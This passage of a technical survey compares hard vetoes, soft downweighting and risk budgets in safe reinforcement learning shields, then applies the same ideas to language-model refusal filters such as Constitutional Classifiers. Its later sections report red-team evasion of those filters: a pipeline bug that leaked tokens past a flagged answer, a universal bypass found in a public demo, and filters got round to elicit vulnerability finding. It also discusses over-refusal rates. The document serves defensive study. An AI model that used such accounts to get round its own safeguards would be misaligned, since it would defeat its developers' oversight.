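This is the best evidence here on the effect of hardness alone, and it suggests that hardness matters little when the agent usually has an acceptable action available. But the soft rule was steep enough to act almost like a veto, and a gentler rule might differ more from a veto. On the grid, the agent had also trained with the soft shield, which may have given the soft version a slight advantage.

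### The effect of better estimates

Changing the quality of the risk estimate had a larger effect than changing the hardness of the constraint. Kwon and colleagues retrained their grid agent without the extra training that teaches its network to predict what happens next, and also tried fewer cost predictors.

| Agent on the grid | Return | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Full soft shield | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| One cost predictor instead of four | 0.77 | 1.24 |
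| No training on what happens next | 0.77 | 1.75 |
| Extra training but no shield | 0.81 | 2.00 |

The shield lost most of its safety benefit without the extra training, but switching the full network from the soft to the hard shield changed return and cost only slightly.

A stricter rule may also reduce return more when the estimates are poor. Kwon and colleagues took the agent without the extra training and multiplied the penalty for exceeding the budget by ten, which brings the soft rule closer to a veto. The cost fell from 1.75 to 0.95, but the return fell from 0.77 to 0.22. The hard variant of the full shield was even stricter but lost only a little return. The two tests used different agents, so the comparison is only suggestive.

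In Pac-Man with perfect sensors, Yang and colleagues also extended the safety rules to look two and then three steps ahead instead of one. Violations fell from 0.82 to 0.65 and then 0.57, while the return rose from 0.81 to 0.86. The weights were zero or one at every horizon, so looking further ahead helped only by improving the choice of which actions to forbid.

Ascari and colleagues used a simulated city to test their shield for whole manoeuvres, which looks much further ahead. The agent chooses among four manoeuvres, each of which takes it to the next intersection in one direction. Half of the episodes take place at school time, when pedestrians block the shortest route to the goal. On the smaller of two maps, the agent has a 30% chance at each step of repeating its previous move whatever it chooses, which imitates a vehicle's inertia.

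All agents trained for 500,000 steps with ten seeds. When the manoeuvre shield learned its safety estimates during training, it had 75% fewer violations on the smaller map than the one-step shield of Yang and colleagues. It had 98% fewer when it learned them beforehand, but that requires a separate phase of data collection. Both kinds of agent found nearly optimal routes.

The sensors had no noise and the rules were certain, so the one-step shield acted as a mask. The experiment therefore doesn't compare soft weights with a veto. The shield forbade moving into a pedestrian's cell, but it didn't account for the chance that a car heading towards a pedestrian would fail to stop. The manoeuvre shield could learn this risk from experience.

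Choosing whole manoeuvres doesn't explain the safety gain, though it may have made the task easier. Agents that used the same four manoeuvres but trained with a limit on expected cost instead of a shield had about five times as many violations as agents with the manoeuvre shield that learned as it went.

On the larger map, the safe route requires a long detour around the school and a military zone. The one-step shield led to few violations, but its agents never learned to reach the goal. Agents that chose manoeuvres and lost points for violations also never learned to reach it, at any of the six penalty sizes that Ascari and colleagues tried. The manoeuvre shield solved the task. It led to 83% fewer violations than the agents with a cost limit when it learned its estimates during training, and almost no violations when it had learned them beforehand. Ascari and colleagues did not test a hard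 veto based on the same long-range estimates, so it might have worked just as well.

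## Residual risk over many steps and with imperfect estimates

A constraint that leaves only a small risk in each decision can leave a large one over a whole journey. If each step causes harm with probability $q$, independently of the others, the probability of at least one harm in $n$ steps is

$$1 - (1 - q)^n$$

Suppose a base policy gives 20% of its probability at each step to unsafe actions, each certain to cause harm. Soft downweighting that multiplies their probability by 0.1 leaves 0.02 out of a new total of 0.82, or a 2.4% chance of harm per step. Over 100 steps, the probability of harm is about 92%. A veto that misses 1% of the unsafe probability leaves a 0.25% chance of harm per step, or about 22% over 100 steps.

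The veto does better here only because it lets through less of the probability of unsafe actions. A soft factor of 0.01 would leave the same risk as the veto. To keep the total risk below 1% over 100 steps, a designer would need a factor of about 0.0004, which means subtracting 7.8 from the logit of every unsafe action.

Harms at different steps are seldom independent, which can change the total risk a good deal. The product formula of Ascari and colleagues, which gave a manoeuvre of ten 98% safe steps a weight of 0.82, assumes that, for a given route, harm at one step is independent of harm at another. If all ten risks came from the same possible sensor fault, the manoeuvre would be 98% safe. The total risk is never more than the sum of the individual risks, however they depend on each other. This is called the union bound.

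### Random leaks and systematic misses

A veto that misses 10% of the unsafe probability leaves a 2.4% chance of an unsafe action per step, the same as a soft factor of 0.1, but the failures are distributed differently. Soft downweighting leaves some chance of sampling any unsafe action at each step, whereas a veto keeps missing the same actions as long as their risk estimates stay the same.

Suppose each situation offers one unsafe action with a base probability of 20%, and the veto misses it in one situation out of ten. The agent takes the unsafe action 20% of the time when the veto misses it and never otherwise. The average is 2.0%, slightly below the soft constraint's 2.4% because the two constraints rescale probabilities differently. The table gives the probability of at least one harm.

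| Draws | Soft factor of 0.1 | Veto, same situation each time | Veto, new situation each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 10 | 22% | 8.9% | 18% |
| 100 | 92% | 10% | 87% |

If the situation stays the same, the risk under the veto levels off at 10%, the probability that the situation is one the veto misses. In a series of new situations, the veto is hardly better than the soft constraint. Most real systems fall somewhere in between, because sensor noise makes the estimate vary a little even when the situation doesn't.

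Accumulated risk matters most when someone wants the harmful outcome and can keep trying. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who repeats the same attempt 500 times has about a 99% chance of succeeding at least once. Keeping that overall chance to 1% would require a chance of about 0.002% per attempt.

If the estimate stays the same, repeating an attempt that a veto has blocked will fail again, so the attacker has to vary the attempts. If the veto has an independent 1% chance of missing each new one, the probability that at least one of 500 succeeds is also about 99%. The attacker can then keep reusing the attempt that worked, whereas the next success against a soft constraint takes another 100 attempts on average.

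A recurring miss is also easier for the developer to reproduce and fix than a random leak, where often the only thing to adjust is the size of the weight. But a thousand cars with the same veto share the same blind spots and may all fail at the same junction, whereas random leaks would be scattered across the fleet.

These comparisons understate the risk of soft downweighting because they assume that it identifies every unsafe action. Like a veto, it relies on risk estimates, and an unsafe action with a low estimate keeps nearly its full weight. If the estimates miss 10% of the unsafe probability and the rest is multiplied by 0.1, the chance of an unsafe action is 4.5% per step, compared with 2.4% for a veto that uses the same estimates. Graded weights narrow this gap by partly downweighting unsafe actions with estimates just below the threshold, but they don't help when the estimates are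 confidently wrong.

### Why a limit on each decision does not limit the total

Risk also accumulates when a veto's estimates are exact, if its threshold allows some risk. Most probabilistic shields evaluate an action as if the agent will behave as safely as possible afterward. If the agent takes another risk instead, the shield evaluates the new action without counting the earlier one. Brorholt and colleagues acknowledge that their shield ignores accumulated risk to keep the computation manageable.

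In a small example from Heck and colleagues, an agent makes two choices in a row. Each time it can play safe or accept a 10% risk of disaster, and at the end it faces another 10% risk that it can't avoid. If the total risk must not exceed 20%, the agent can accept one of the optional risks, for a total of 19%, but not both, which would bring the total to 27.1%.

A shield that allows any action with up to twice the risk of the safest one permits both risky actions, because each raises the risk from 10% to 19%. To allow one of them and stay within the limit, a shield must permit the second only if the agent did not take the first, so it needs to keep a record of what the agent has done.

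### Why no shield can be both safe and fully permissive

Heck and colleagues prove that for any limit strictly between zero and one, there is an environment in which no shield, even one with memory, can both keep every policy within the limit and leave unchanged every policy that already meets it.

Their environment has five states, which we can picture as a start, a north junction, a south junction, a crash and a safe arrival. From the start, chance sends the car to either junction with a probability of one half. At each junction the car can take a safe road or a shortcut on which it is certain to crash. The limit on the probability of a crash is 0.5. Three policies matter:

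- The first takes the shortcut only at the north junction. It crashes half the time, so it meets the limit.
- The second takes the shortcut only at the south junction and also meets the limit.
- The third takes the shortcut at both junctions and always crashes.

A safe shield must change what the third policy does at one junction or the other. If it intervenes at the north junction, it must also change the first policy, which was already within the limit, because the car arrives there with the same history and proposed action under both policies. If it intervenes at the south junction instead, it must likewise change the second policy, which was also within the limit.

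The argument extends to other limits if the first step can also lead straight to a crash or a safe arrival. For a limit of 10%, suppose the car has a 5% chance of reaching each junction and a 5% chance of crashing immediately, and otherwise arrives safely. One shortcut then brings the total crash risk to 10%, and two bring it to 15%.

The probability of a crash depends on everything the policy might do, but the shield observes only one course of events. When the limit on that probability is zero, this doesn't matter, because either shortcut breaks the limit by itself. That is why the classical shield can be both safe and minimally interfering.

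### Optimistic, pessimistic and saturated shields

A shield must therefore assume something about what the policy would have done elsewhere. Heck and colleagues' optimistic shield assumes that it would have acted as safely as possible. The shield keeps a running total of the extra risk the agent has taken:

$$\sum_k \Pr(h_k)\,\big(Q_{\min}(s_k, d_k) - V_{\min}(s_k)\big)$$

Here $V_{\min}(s_k)$ is the lowest achievable probability of harm from state $s_k$. $Q_{\min}(s_k, d_k)$ is the probability of harm if the agent now draws its action from the distribution $d_k$ and behaves as safely as possible afterwards. $\Pr(h_k)$ is the probability of the history up to that point. The shield accepts the agent's choices if this total is at most the limit minus the lowest risk achievable from the start.

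In the example with two successive risks, this allowance is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. The first risk uses 0.09, so the shield allows it. The second would add 0.9 × 0.09 = 0.081, so the shield blocks it. But at the two junctions, each shortcut uses 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, which exactly equals the allowance there, so the shield allows both and the policy always crashes.

The pessimistic shield assumes that the policy would have acted as dangerously as possible elsewhere. It permits only the safest actions until the agent has built up enough credit by being cautious. At the junctions it blocks both shortcuts, although it could safely have allowed one. In the other example, if the agent accepts the first risk only half the time, the optimistic shield counts 0.045 against its allowance of 0.1 and permits the choice. The pessimistic shield requires a credit of 0.071, but the agent has only 0.0405, so the shield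 intervenes.

The optimistic shield never interferes with a policy that meets the limit, but it guarantees only that the choices along the observed path are ones that some safe policy could have made. The pessimistic shield guarantees the limit for every policy. It leaves the agent alone only when no unsafe policy could have made the same choices so far. (Brorholt and colleagues use "optimistic" differently, for a shield that assumes the lowest risk consistent with its data.)

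A saturated shield is a safe shield that can't allow any further policy without becoming unsafe. The junction example has many. One allows the northern shortcut and forbids the southern one, and another does the reverse. A third lets the car take each shortcut up to half the time. They all keep the probability of a crash at or below 0.5, but none allows everything that the others do, so the designer has to choose how to allocate the permitted risk.

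Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield always exists, but the proof doesn't provide a general way to compute one, so they work towards it step by step. They start with a shield that allows only the safest actions, then add choices that an agent has made or proposed, one at a time. They keep each addition only if the most dangerous policy that the shield would then allow still meets the limit. The order matters because an unimportant choice added early can use up allowed risk that a more useful one needs later.

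The system can build the shield offline from a log or online between episodes. The online version blocks a new risky choice the first time and may allow it from the next episode on. Updating the shield within an episode would break the guarantee. Starting from the same initial shield, an update would admit the northern shortcut if the car reached the north junction and the southern one if it reached the south junction. Each update would look safe, but the car would crash every time.

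### How the shields performed

The next table gives some of Heck and colleagues' results for agents trained to maximise reward without regard to safety. In the power-management task, the agent tries to serve as many requests as possible before a battery runs out. In the drone tasks, it makes deliveries while avoiding obstacles and other drones. Each cell gives the probability of harm and then the share of actions the shield allowed.

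| Task and limit | No shield | Classical shield | Per-step shield | Online shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power management, 0.01 | 0.479 | 0.000, 77% | 0.479, 100% | 0.010, 79% |
| Power management, 0.2 | 0.479 | 0.000, 77% | 0.479, 100% | 0.062, 87% |
| Smaller drone task, 0.05 | 0.240 | 0.000, 21% | 0.001, 21% | 0.049, 25% |
| Smaller drone task, 0.2 | 0.240 | 0.000, 21% | 0.240, 100% | 0.160, 54% |
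| Larger drone task, 0.2 | 0.912 | 0.000, 16% | 0.139, 92% | 0.197, 73% |

In power management with a limit of 0.01, the per-step shield blocked nothing and left the risk at 0.479. The online shield reduced the risk to 0.010 and allowed 79% of actions. The classical shield allowed only two percentage points fewer with no risk, so tolerating some risk gained little there. In the larger drone task, tolerating some risk raised the share of allowed actions from 16% to 73%.

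The per-step shield often behaved either like the classical shield or like no shield. In the larger drone task, it stayed within the limit and was more permissive than the online shield, but its design does not guarantee this. The results cover the first 50 steps of each run, and those for the online shield are approximate because they come from simulation.

Memory mattered more in some tasks than in others. Heck and colleagues also built safe shields that ignore the agent's history. In power management, these allowed about as many actions as the shields with memory, but in the larger drone task they allowed only 16% of actions, the same as the classical shield.

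All these shields need a complete and correct model of the environment. The online shield is also slower, at about 700 checks per second in the smaller drone task compared with 2,700 for the classical shield. That would still be fast enough for many applications.

### Dividing the limit among the steps

A simpler way to guarantee a limit on total risk is to divide the limit among the steps in advance. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) gives each step its own threshold and requires the thresholds to add up to no more than the overall limit. For a limit of 1% over 100 steps, each threshold could be 0.01%. If an action's risk exceeds the threshold for its step, a backup policy trained only to avoid harm takes over. The guarantee holds only if the backup policy meets the limit from every starting state and the system checks each threshold correctly.

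Soft downweighting can follow the same plan. If exponential weights reduce the expected risk of the next action to 0.01% in every state, then by the union bound the total risk over 100 steps is at most 1%. This requires accurate estimates and at least one sufficiently safe action in every state. The car with the uncertain sensors needs a $\lambda$ of about 35 to meet this limit, and more than 99.9% of the time it then brakes or does nothing. Under a strict limit on total risk, soft downweighting therefore differs little from a veto in practice.

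Dividing the risk limit equally among steps is needlessly strict when risks are uneven. An agent that needs to take a single 0.5% risk during the 100 steps can't, even though it would stay well within the overall limit of 1%.

### Risk budgets

An agent can avoid this waste by carrying its remaining risk from step to step. In *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025) add a number to each state that represents the highest probability of harm the agent may still incur. It starts at the overall limit $p$. With each action, the agent also chooses a budget for every state that might come next, subject to two rules:

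- The average of the next budgets, weighted by the probability of each state, must not exceed the current budget.
- No budget may be lower than the smallest risk achievable from that state.

Under these rules, the agent must give an unsafe state a budget of one, because the smallest achievable risk there is one. The average budget starts at $p$ and never increases, so the probability of reaching an unsafe state is at most $p$.

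In the two-junction example, the car begins with a budget of 0.5. It can assign a budget of one to the north junction and zero to the south, which averages 0.5, and then take only the northern shortcut, or it can do the reverse. This allows both safe policies from the impossibility proof but rules out the policy that takes both shortcuts. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because an ordinary shield has to rely on a guess about what the policy would do at the other junction, whereas here the agent sets the budgets for both junctions before observing which one it will reach.

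The method needs the transition probabilities for everything relevant to safety and upper bounds on the smallest achievable risks. The standard algorithm, value iteration, approaches these risks from below, so stopping it early would make the agent appear safer than it is. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore use variants that produce upper bounds.

*ProSh* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) does not use the model. It learns a critic that estimates the lowest achievable future cost after each action, and it sets a budget for expected cost instead of the probability of harm. If the agent's proposed distribution over actions would exceed the budget, ProSh mixes in the action with the lowest estimated cost until the expected cost meets the budget. Suppose the budget is 0.5, and the agent proposes to take an action with cost 1 with probability 0.8 and an action with cost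 0 otherwise. ProSh moves 37.5% of the first action's probability to the second, which reduces the expected cost from 0.8 to 0.5.

When the policy is over budget, this method reduces the probability of every action except the safest by the same factor, however risky each one is. When the policy is within budget, the method leaves it unchanged. Strictly speaking, this is neither a hard veto nor soft downweighting, but like soft downweighting it can allow an action some of the time. In one of the paper's examples, the cost limit is 0.5 and the best policy takes a costly action half the time. A classical shield would block that action altogether, as would a rule that caps the cost of each individual run.

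The guarantee depends on the critic. If its largest error anywhere is $\Delta$, the starting budget is $x_0$ and the cost discount factor is $\gamma_c$, then the expected discounted cost is at most

$$x_0 + \frac{2\Delta}{1 - \gamma_c}$$

provided that the starting budget covers the lowest cost the critic considers achievable. With a discount factor of 0.99, an error of 0.05 adds 10 to the bound. The experiments used cost limits of 5 and 10, so an error of that size would at least double the permitted cost. A developer also can't measure the largest error over all states and actions in a realistic environment. And because the bound applies to expected cost, some runs may cost far more.

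ProSh also gives the agent less control over where it uses its budget. After each step, the budget adjusts for differences in the lowest achievable cost of the possible next states, but the agent can't favour one of those states over another. It would have a budget of 0.5 at each of the two junctions, so it could take each shortcut half the time but could not reserve its whole budget for the more rewarding one. Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli accordingly prove that the method can reach the best safe policy only in environments where actions have predictable results.

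In tests on six simulated robot tasks with three random seeds each, ProSh mostly stayed within its cost limits, even during training. It met the limit throughout in the two running tasks and after a few steps in the two circling tasks, but had small violations in the two tasks with a goal and hazards. PPO-Sauté, which includes each run's remaining safety budget in the agent's state, was safe in all six tasks but earned very little reward in the two with a goal and hazards. It earned the most reward of any method in one of the running tasks, so a cap on individual runs doesn't always reduce reward much.

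### Shields for uncertain models

Budgets prevent risk from accumulating unnoticed, but they don't correct errors in the estimates. *Robust* shields, such as Brorholt and colleagues' cautious shield, assume the worst probabilities that the data allow. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, with high confidence, its shield permits only actions that meet a risk threshold under the true probabilities. But the threshold applies to each action separately, so the total risk can still grow over many steps.

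*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) combines the two ideas. The method samples each action many times in a simulator and computes a range for the probability of each result. The agent then divides its risk budget as before, but the average of the next budgets must stay within the current budget for every set of probabilities in those ranges. If all the ranges contain the true probabilities, the total risk stays within the limit.

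The ranges can be wide. If an action has never caused a crash in 100 trials, and the model's 1,000 transitions share a 5% allowance for error, the range for the probability of a crash still extends to about 10%. After 20,000 trials without a crash, the largest number used in the experiments, it extends to about 0.05%. A shield that used the observed frequency would set the risk to zero in both cases.

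No number of trials alone can prove that a crash is impossible. The designer must also know which transitions can occur, or know a minimum probability for every possible transition. If that minimum is 1%, for example, enough trials without a given result can rule it out with high confidence.

The guarantee also depends on the confidence level, which was 95% in the experiments, so there may be a 5% chance that some range is wrong and the guarantee fails. If the limit on harm is 1%, the overall probability of harm could be close to 6% in the worst case, mostly because the model may be faulty. A designer who wants a very low total risk has to raise the confidence level as well as tighten the limit.

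In three simulated environments, each with two variants, the robust shields met their safety limits, while shields built from observed frequencies often broke theirs when samples were few. Each safety figure came from only 15 episodes, too few to detect a violation rate of a few per cent, so the proof is better evidence of safety than the test. With small samples, the robust shields were also much more cautious, and their agents earned less reward. In one variant of Pac-Man, the ranges were at first so wide that no shield could meet the limit. With more data, the ranges narrowed and the agents' rewards approached those of agents whose shield used the true probabilities.

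## Vetoes in language models: token masks and refusal filters

Shields get their guarantees from a model of everything an action might lead to, and nobody has such a model for text. A language model's actions are tokens, which are almost never harmful individually, but a whole answer can be. A designer therefore has to decide whether to veto tokens or answers. Even when both kinds of veto block exactly the same answers, the model can write quite different answers under each.

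### Masking tokens or vetoing whole answers

Suppose a model writes two-token answers. The first token is A or B with equal probability. The second token makes the answer safe with probability 0.1 after A and 0.9 after B.

A token mask doesn't touch the first token, since both A and B can still lead to a safe answer. It then removes the unsafe second tokens, so half of all answers still start with A. A veto on whole answers conditions the policy on the answer being safe, which gives A a probability of

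$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.1}{0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.9} = 0.1$$

| Answer | Base policy | Token mask | Veto on whole answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then safe | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| A, then unsafe | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| B, then safe | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| B, then unsafe | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |

The mask preserves the relative probabilities of the allowed tokens at each step, but not those of the allowed answers. It makes the safe answer that starts with A ten times as likely as before and the one that starts with B only slightly more likely. Over whole answers, its KL divergence from the base policy is 1.20. The veto on answers has a divergence of 0.69, the minimum for a policy that gives only safe answers.

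The difference also affects safety when the check is imperfect. Suppose the check misses a tenth of the unsafe probability after either first token. After A, that leaves 0.09 of unsafe probability against 0.10 of safe, so 47% of the answers that get through are unsafe. After B, about 1% are. The token mask still starts with A half the time, so 24% of its answers are unsafe, compared with 9% under the veto on whole answers.

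To get the right probabilities one token at a time, the model would have to draw each token $a$ after the text so far, $h$, with probability

$$\pi(a \mid h, \text{safe}) = \pi(a \mid h)\, \frac{c(h, a)}{c(h)}$$

where $c$ is the probability that the base policy, continuing from that point, finishes with a safe answer. In the example, $c$ is 0.1 after A, 0.9 after B and 0.5 at the start. This is the formula of Yang and colleagues' probabilistic shield, except that it judges safety at the end of the answer. A hard veto on answers is therefore the same thing as soft downweighting of tokens.

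### What research on constrained decoding adds

Most work on this difference concerns format, not safety. A programmer who needs output in a fixed form, such as valid code, can specify that form as a grammar, a set of rules for which strings are valid. A parser follows the text as the model generates it. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) explains that the parser masks every token that would provably lead outside the grammar.

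Park and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that such masks distort the model's probabilities. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives an example in which a model writes strings of five binary digits, all equally likely, and the grammar requires that a string starting with 0 contain only zeros. Sixteen valid strings start with 1 and one starts with 0, so each should have a probability of 1/17. Under the mask, the first digit is still 0 half the time, and the mask then forces the remaining digits to be 0, so 00000 gets a probability of 1/2. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) extends the observation to speculative decoding, which speeds up a language model by having a process that needs less compute draft tokens for the model to check.

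Correcting the distortion exactly requires $c$, which depends on the total probability of all valid continuations. *GrammarRL* (2026) calls this total generally impractical to compute. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) describes two alternatives. The first, rejection sampling on whole outputs, gives the right probabilities but, as with single actions, is slow when few outputs pass. If each of 200 tokens had an independent 1% chance of breaking the rule, the model would need about seven attempts on average. The second, a method by Park and colleagues, starts with an overestimate of $c$ and lowers it as sampling turns up invalid beginnings. In the two-token example, the probabilities would move gradually from 50/50 towards 10/90.

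*GrammarRL* keeps the mask and trains the model under it, with a reward for each complete output and a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model. If outputs that start with A tend to score badly, the model can learn to start with B. As with Huang and Ontañón's masked agents, training updates the same policy that the model acts with.

A parser can check after each token whether code is still valid, but no parser can check whether text is harmful. Anthropic's research summary *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) contrasts recipes for mustard, which are allowed, with recipes for mustard gas, which are not. A ban on the word "mustard" would block both, and anyone could get around it by using another name for the gas.

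### A classifier that stops the answer

A refusal filter is a separate classifier that scores a request or an answer by its meaning and blocks the exchange when the score passes a threshold. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe a filter for Claude that covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Developers can also train or steer a model to refuse without a separate filter.

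The researchers began with a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. It permits explaining high-school chemistry, for example, but not acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model then wrote requests and answers for every category, and the researchers translated and paraphrased these to add variety. They used the results to train two classifiers, one for requests and one for answers.

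After each token the model writes, the answer classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate exceeds the threshold, the system stops the answer and replaces it with a refusal. The estimate corresponds to $1 - c$, but the filter doesn't use it to reweight the next token. A refusal filter is therefore a form of replacement, like a shield that always brakes when it intervenes.

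Suppose the two-token model has a filter with accurate estimates and a threshold of 0.5. After A, the estimated probability of an unsafe answer is 0.9, so the filter stops every answer that starts with A, including the one in ten that would have been safe. After B, the estimate is 0.1, so the filter stops the answer only if the second token makes it unsafe. The filter refuses 55% of the time, and 5 of those 55 percentage points are over-refusals. A threshold of 0.95 would avoid the over-refusals because the filter would stop only answers that had already become unsafe, but by then the user would have seen the first token. In a long answer, a filter with such a high threshold may let through much of the harmful content.

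In the first large test, people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get around a prototype. None found a single method that drew detailed answers to all ten test questions. One apparent success came from a fault in the surrounding software, which passed on up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer, so a veto can fail even when its risk estimate is right.

The prototype refused too many harmless requests, so the researchers trained another version. Anthropic reports that 86% of synthetic evasion attempts succeeded against the unprotected model and 4.4% against the new filter. The filter required 23.7% more computation and raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. That is about 19 extra refusals in the sample of 5,000 conversations, too few to be statistically significant.

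The long human test and the low refusal rate therefore come from different versions of the system. In a public demonstration in February 2025, one participant found a method that worked on all eight questions.

### A cheap probe and a second stage

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, rebuilt the filter to judge the request and answer together, because some answers look harmless on their own. Using a fairly large classifier this way on all traffic took 50% more compute than the previous filter, so they split the work into two stages.

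The first stage is a linear probe. Its score is a weighted sum of the guarded model's activations, the large arrays of numbers the model computes as it generates text. Since the activations already exist, the probe adds very little computation. By the paper's estimate for one mid-sized open model, the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

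The probe's score is an average over recent tokens, so one odd word can't trigger it. Its training also differs from that of the earlier answer classifier. If two answers share a harmless opening and one later turns harmful, ordinary training would push the score for the opening towards 0.5. That is the right estimate of the chance of harm, but a poor reason to interrupt. Cunningham and colleagues give little weight to errors at tokens where the probe's score is low, so the probe can score the opening as harmless and let the answer continue. In the two-token example, a probe trained this way would stop the answer at an unsafe second token rather than at A.

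If the probe's score passes a first threshold, the exchange goes to a second stage, a separate language model trained as a classifier. The system then combines both scores, which are logits:

$$z = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

The system uses only this combined score to decide whether to refuse. Suppose the final threshold is zero and the probe gives an exchange a score of 2. If the classifier gives −3, the combined score is −0.25 and the answer continues. If the classifier gives −1, the combined score is 0.65 and the system refuses. A rule that required both scores to be above zero would have allowed both exchanges, and a rule that required only one would have blocked both. Combining the scores before applying the threshold takes into account how confident each stage is. It also helps that the probe and the classifier tend to make less similar mistakes than two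 separate classifiers do.

The first threshold can be low because when the probe flags a harmless exchange, the system only does some extra computation, and the user usually notices nothing. But an exchange that the probe passes never reaches the second stage, so no later check corrects the probe's misses.

Cunningham and colleagues ran the system alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 on real traffic for a month. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% of traffic for refusal, or roughly one in 110 of the exchanges the probe passed on. The table compares four designs. A serious failure is an evasion method that worked on more than five of the eight test questions.

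| System | Computing cost, relative to the first | Serious failures found | Attempts | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, without a probe | 28% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with a probe | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

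The saving in computation is clear. The failure counts suggest that the three newer designs are harder to evade than the first, but the counts are too small to rank those three. Specialists outside the test programme also found general ways to evade the two-stage system that has no probe, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

OpenAI also uses two tiers. According to Cunningham and colleagues, its first tier is a light filter that recognises high-risk topics, and a classifier that needs more computation runs only when the filter detects one. Anthropic's first stage instead checks for attempts to evade the safeguards. A topic filter would presumably send most harmless questions about dangerous pathogens to the second tier. This uses more computation but doesn't by itself lead to a refusal.

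### What a refusal rate measures

The final filter that Cunningham and colleagues describe flags 0.05% of all queries, about a third less than the 0.073% their table gives for the previous generation. They also compare the 0.05% with the first version's 0.38%, which would be a fall of 87%, but the 0.38% measures an increase in refusals, estimated from a small sample. The two intermediate designs refused slightly less than the final one.

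Neither figure measures over-refusal. The flag rate includes requests that the filter was right to block, and it is averaged over all users, most of whom never ask about anything close to weapons. If 1% of queries concerned chemistry or biology and all the refusals fell on them, an overall rate of 0.05% would mean that the filter refused 5% of those queries. Cunningham and colleagues did find that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

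To compare classifiers, they set each one's threshold so that it flags 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots. They then compare how many harmful exchanges each classifier misses. This is fairer than comparing classifiers at the thresholds their developers chose, but it gives little information about users whose work is in a flagged subject.

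### The safety margin in Claude Fable 5

A low threshold affected those users in June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. A small group of trusted organisations received the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, as Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5's cybersecurity filters block clearly harmful requests and ambiguous ones, such as finding vulnerabilities, which both attackers and defenders do. They also block a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless but have a small chance of being harmful. Anthropic made this margin much larger than in any earlier release.

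Like any lowered threshold, the margin allows for errors in the risk estimate. It also gives some protection against deliberate evasion, because an attacker who gets a request just past the filter will often have reached only the margin, where the answers are unlikely to help them.

Anthropic trains the classifiers to distinguish four grades of cybersecurity use, from clearly dangerous to clearly benign, but the final decision is less fine-grained. The margin largely coincides with the low-risk grade of dual-use work, meaning work that has both harmless and harmful applications. A user whose request falls into the margin still gets the same treatment as one who asks for an attack tool.

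Three days after the release, the US government imposed export controls on both models. It had learned that researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite the filters. Anthropic suspended access and trained a new classifier that blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases. The company acknowledged that the classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. It also said that the method had unlocked routine defensive work that much weaker models could do. If so, the new classifier flags more harmless requests in order to close a gap that carried little risk.

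Anthropic at first blocked almost all biology requests to Fable 5. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says this was deliberate, because waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months. In August, the company rewrote the filter's constitution with detailed exceptions for harmless uses, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. In its tests, interventions on biology requests fell by about 85%. Questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork now mostly get through, while virology, toxicology and molecular design remain blocked.

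Such a reduction can come from a higher threshold, which also lets through more harmful requests, or from a more accurate classifier, which can let through more harmless requests without missing more harmful ones. Anthropic attributes the change to a better classifier and says the classifier still generally responds to harmful and dual-use research content. But it doesn't give miss rates from before and after the change, so outsiders can't tell how much of the 85% came from better accuracy and how much from a higher threshold.

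Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September with a wider margin in cybersecurity because the model was more capable, but reported fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. If both are true, the classifier must have improved. Fable 5.1's safeguards were still more likely to respond than those of Claude Opus 5, a less capable model.

### Falling back to a weaker model

When one of these filters blocks a request, a weaker model usually answers it instead. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the system reruns the request on an Opus model, notifies the user of the switch, and labels the reply with the name of the model that wrote it. The conversation stays with the weaker model until the user switches back. Users can turn off automatic switching so that a blocked request pauses the conversation instead. Fable 5's filter for requests about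 developing advanced AI originally worked without any notice, but Anthropic made it visible after criticism that the programmer Simon Willison recorded.

In safe reinforcement learning terms, the weaker model is a failsafe controller. The veto on Fable's answer remains absolute, but the replacement is more useful than a fixed refusal. This makes a low threshold easier to justify, because a false alarm gives the user a lower-quality answer instead of no answer. The remaining risk after a block is that the weaker model gives a harmful answer. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's tests of attacks on Fable 5.1, every successful attack ran on the fallback model.

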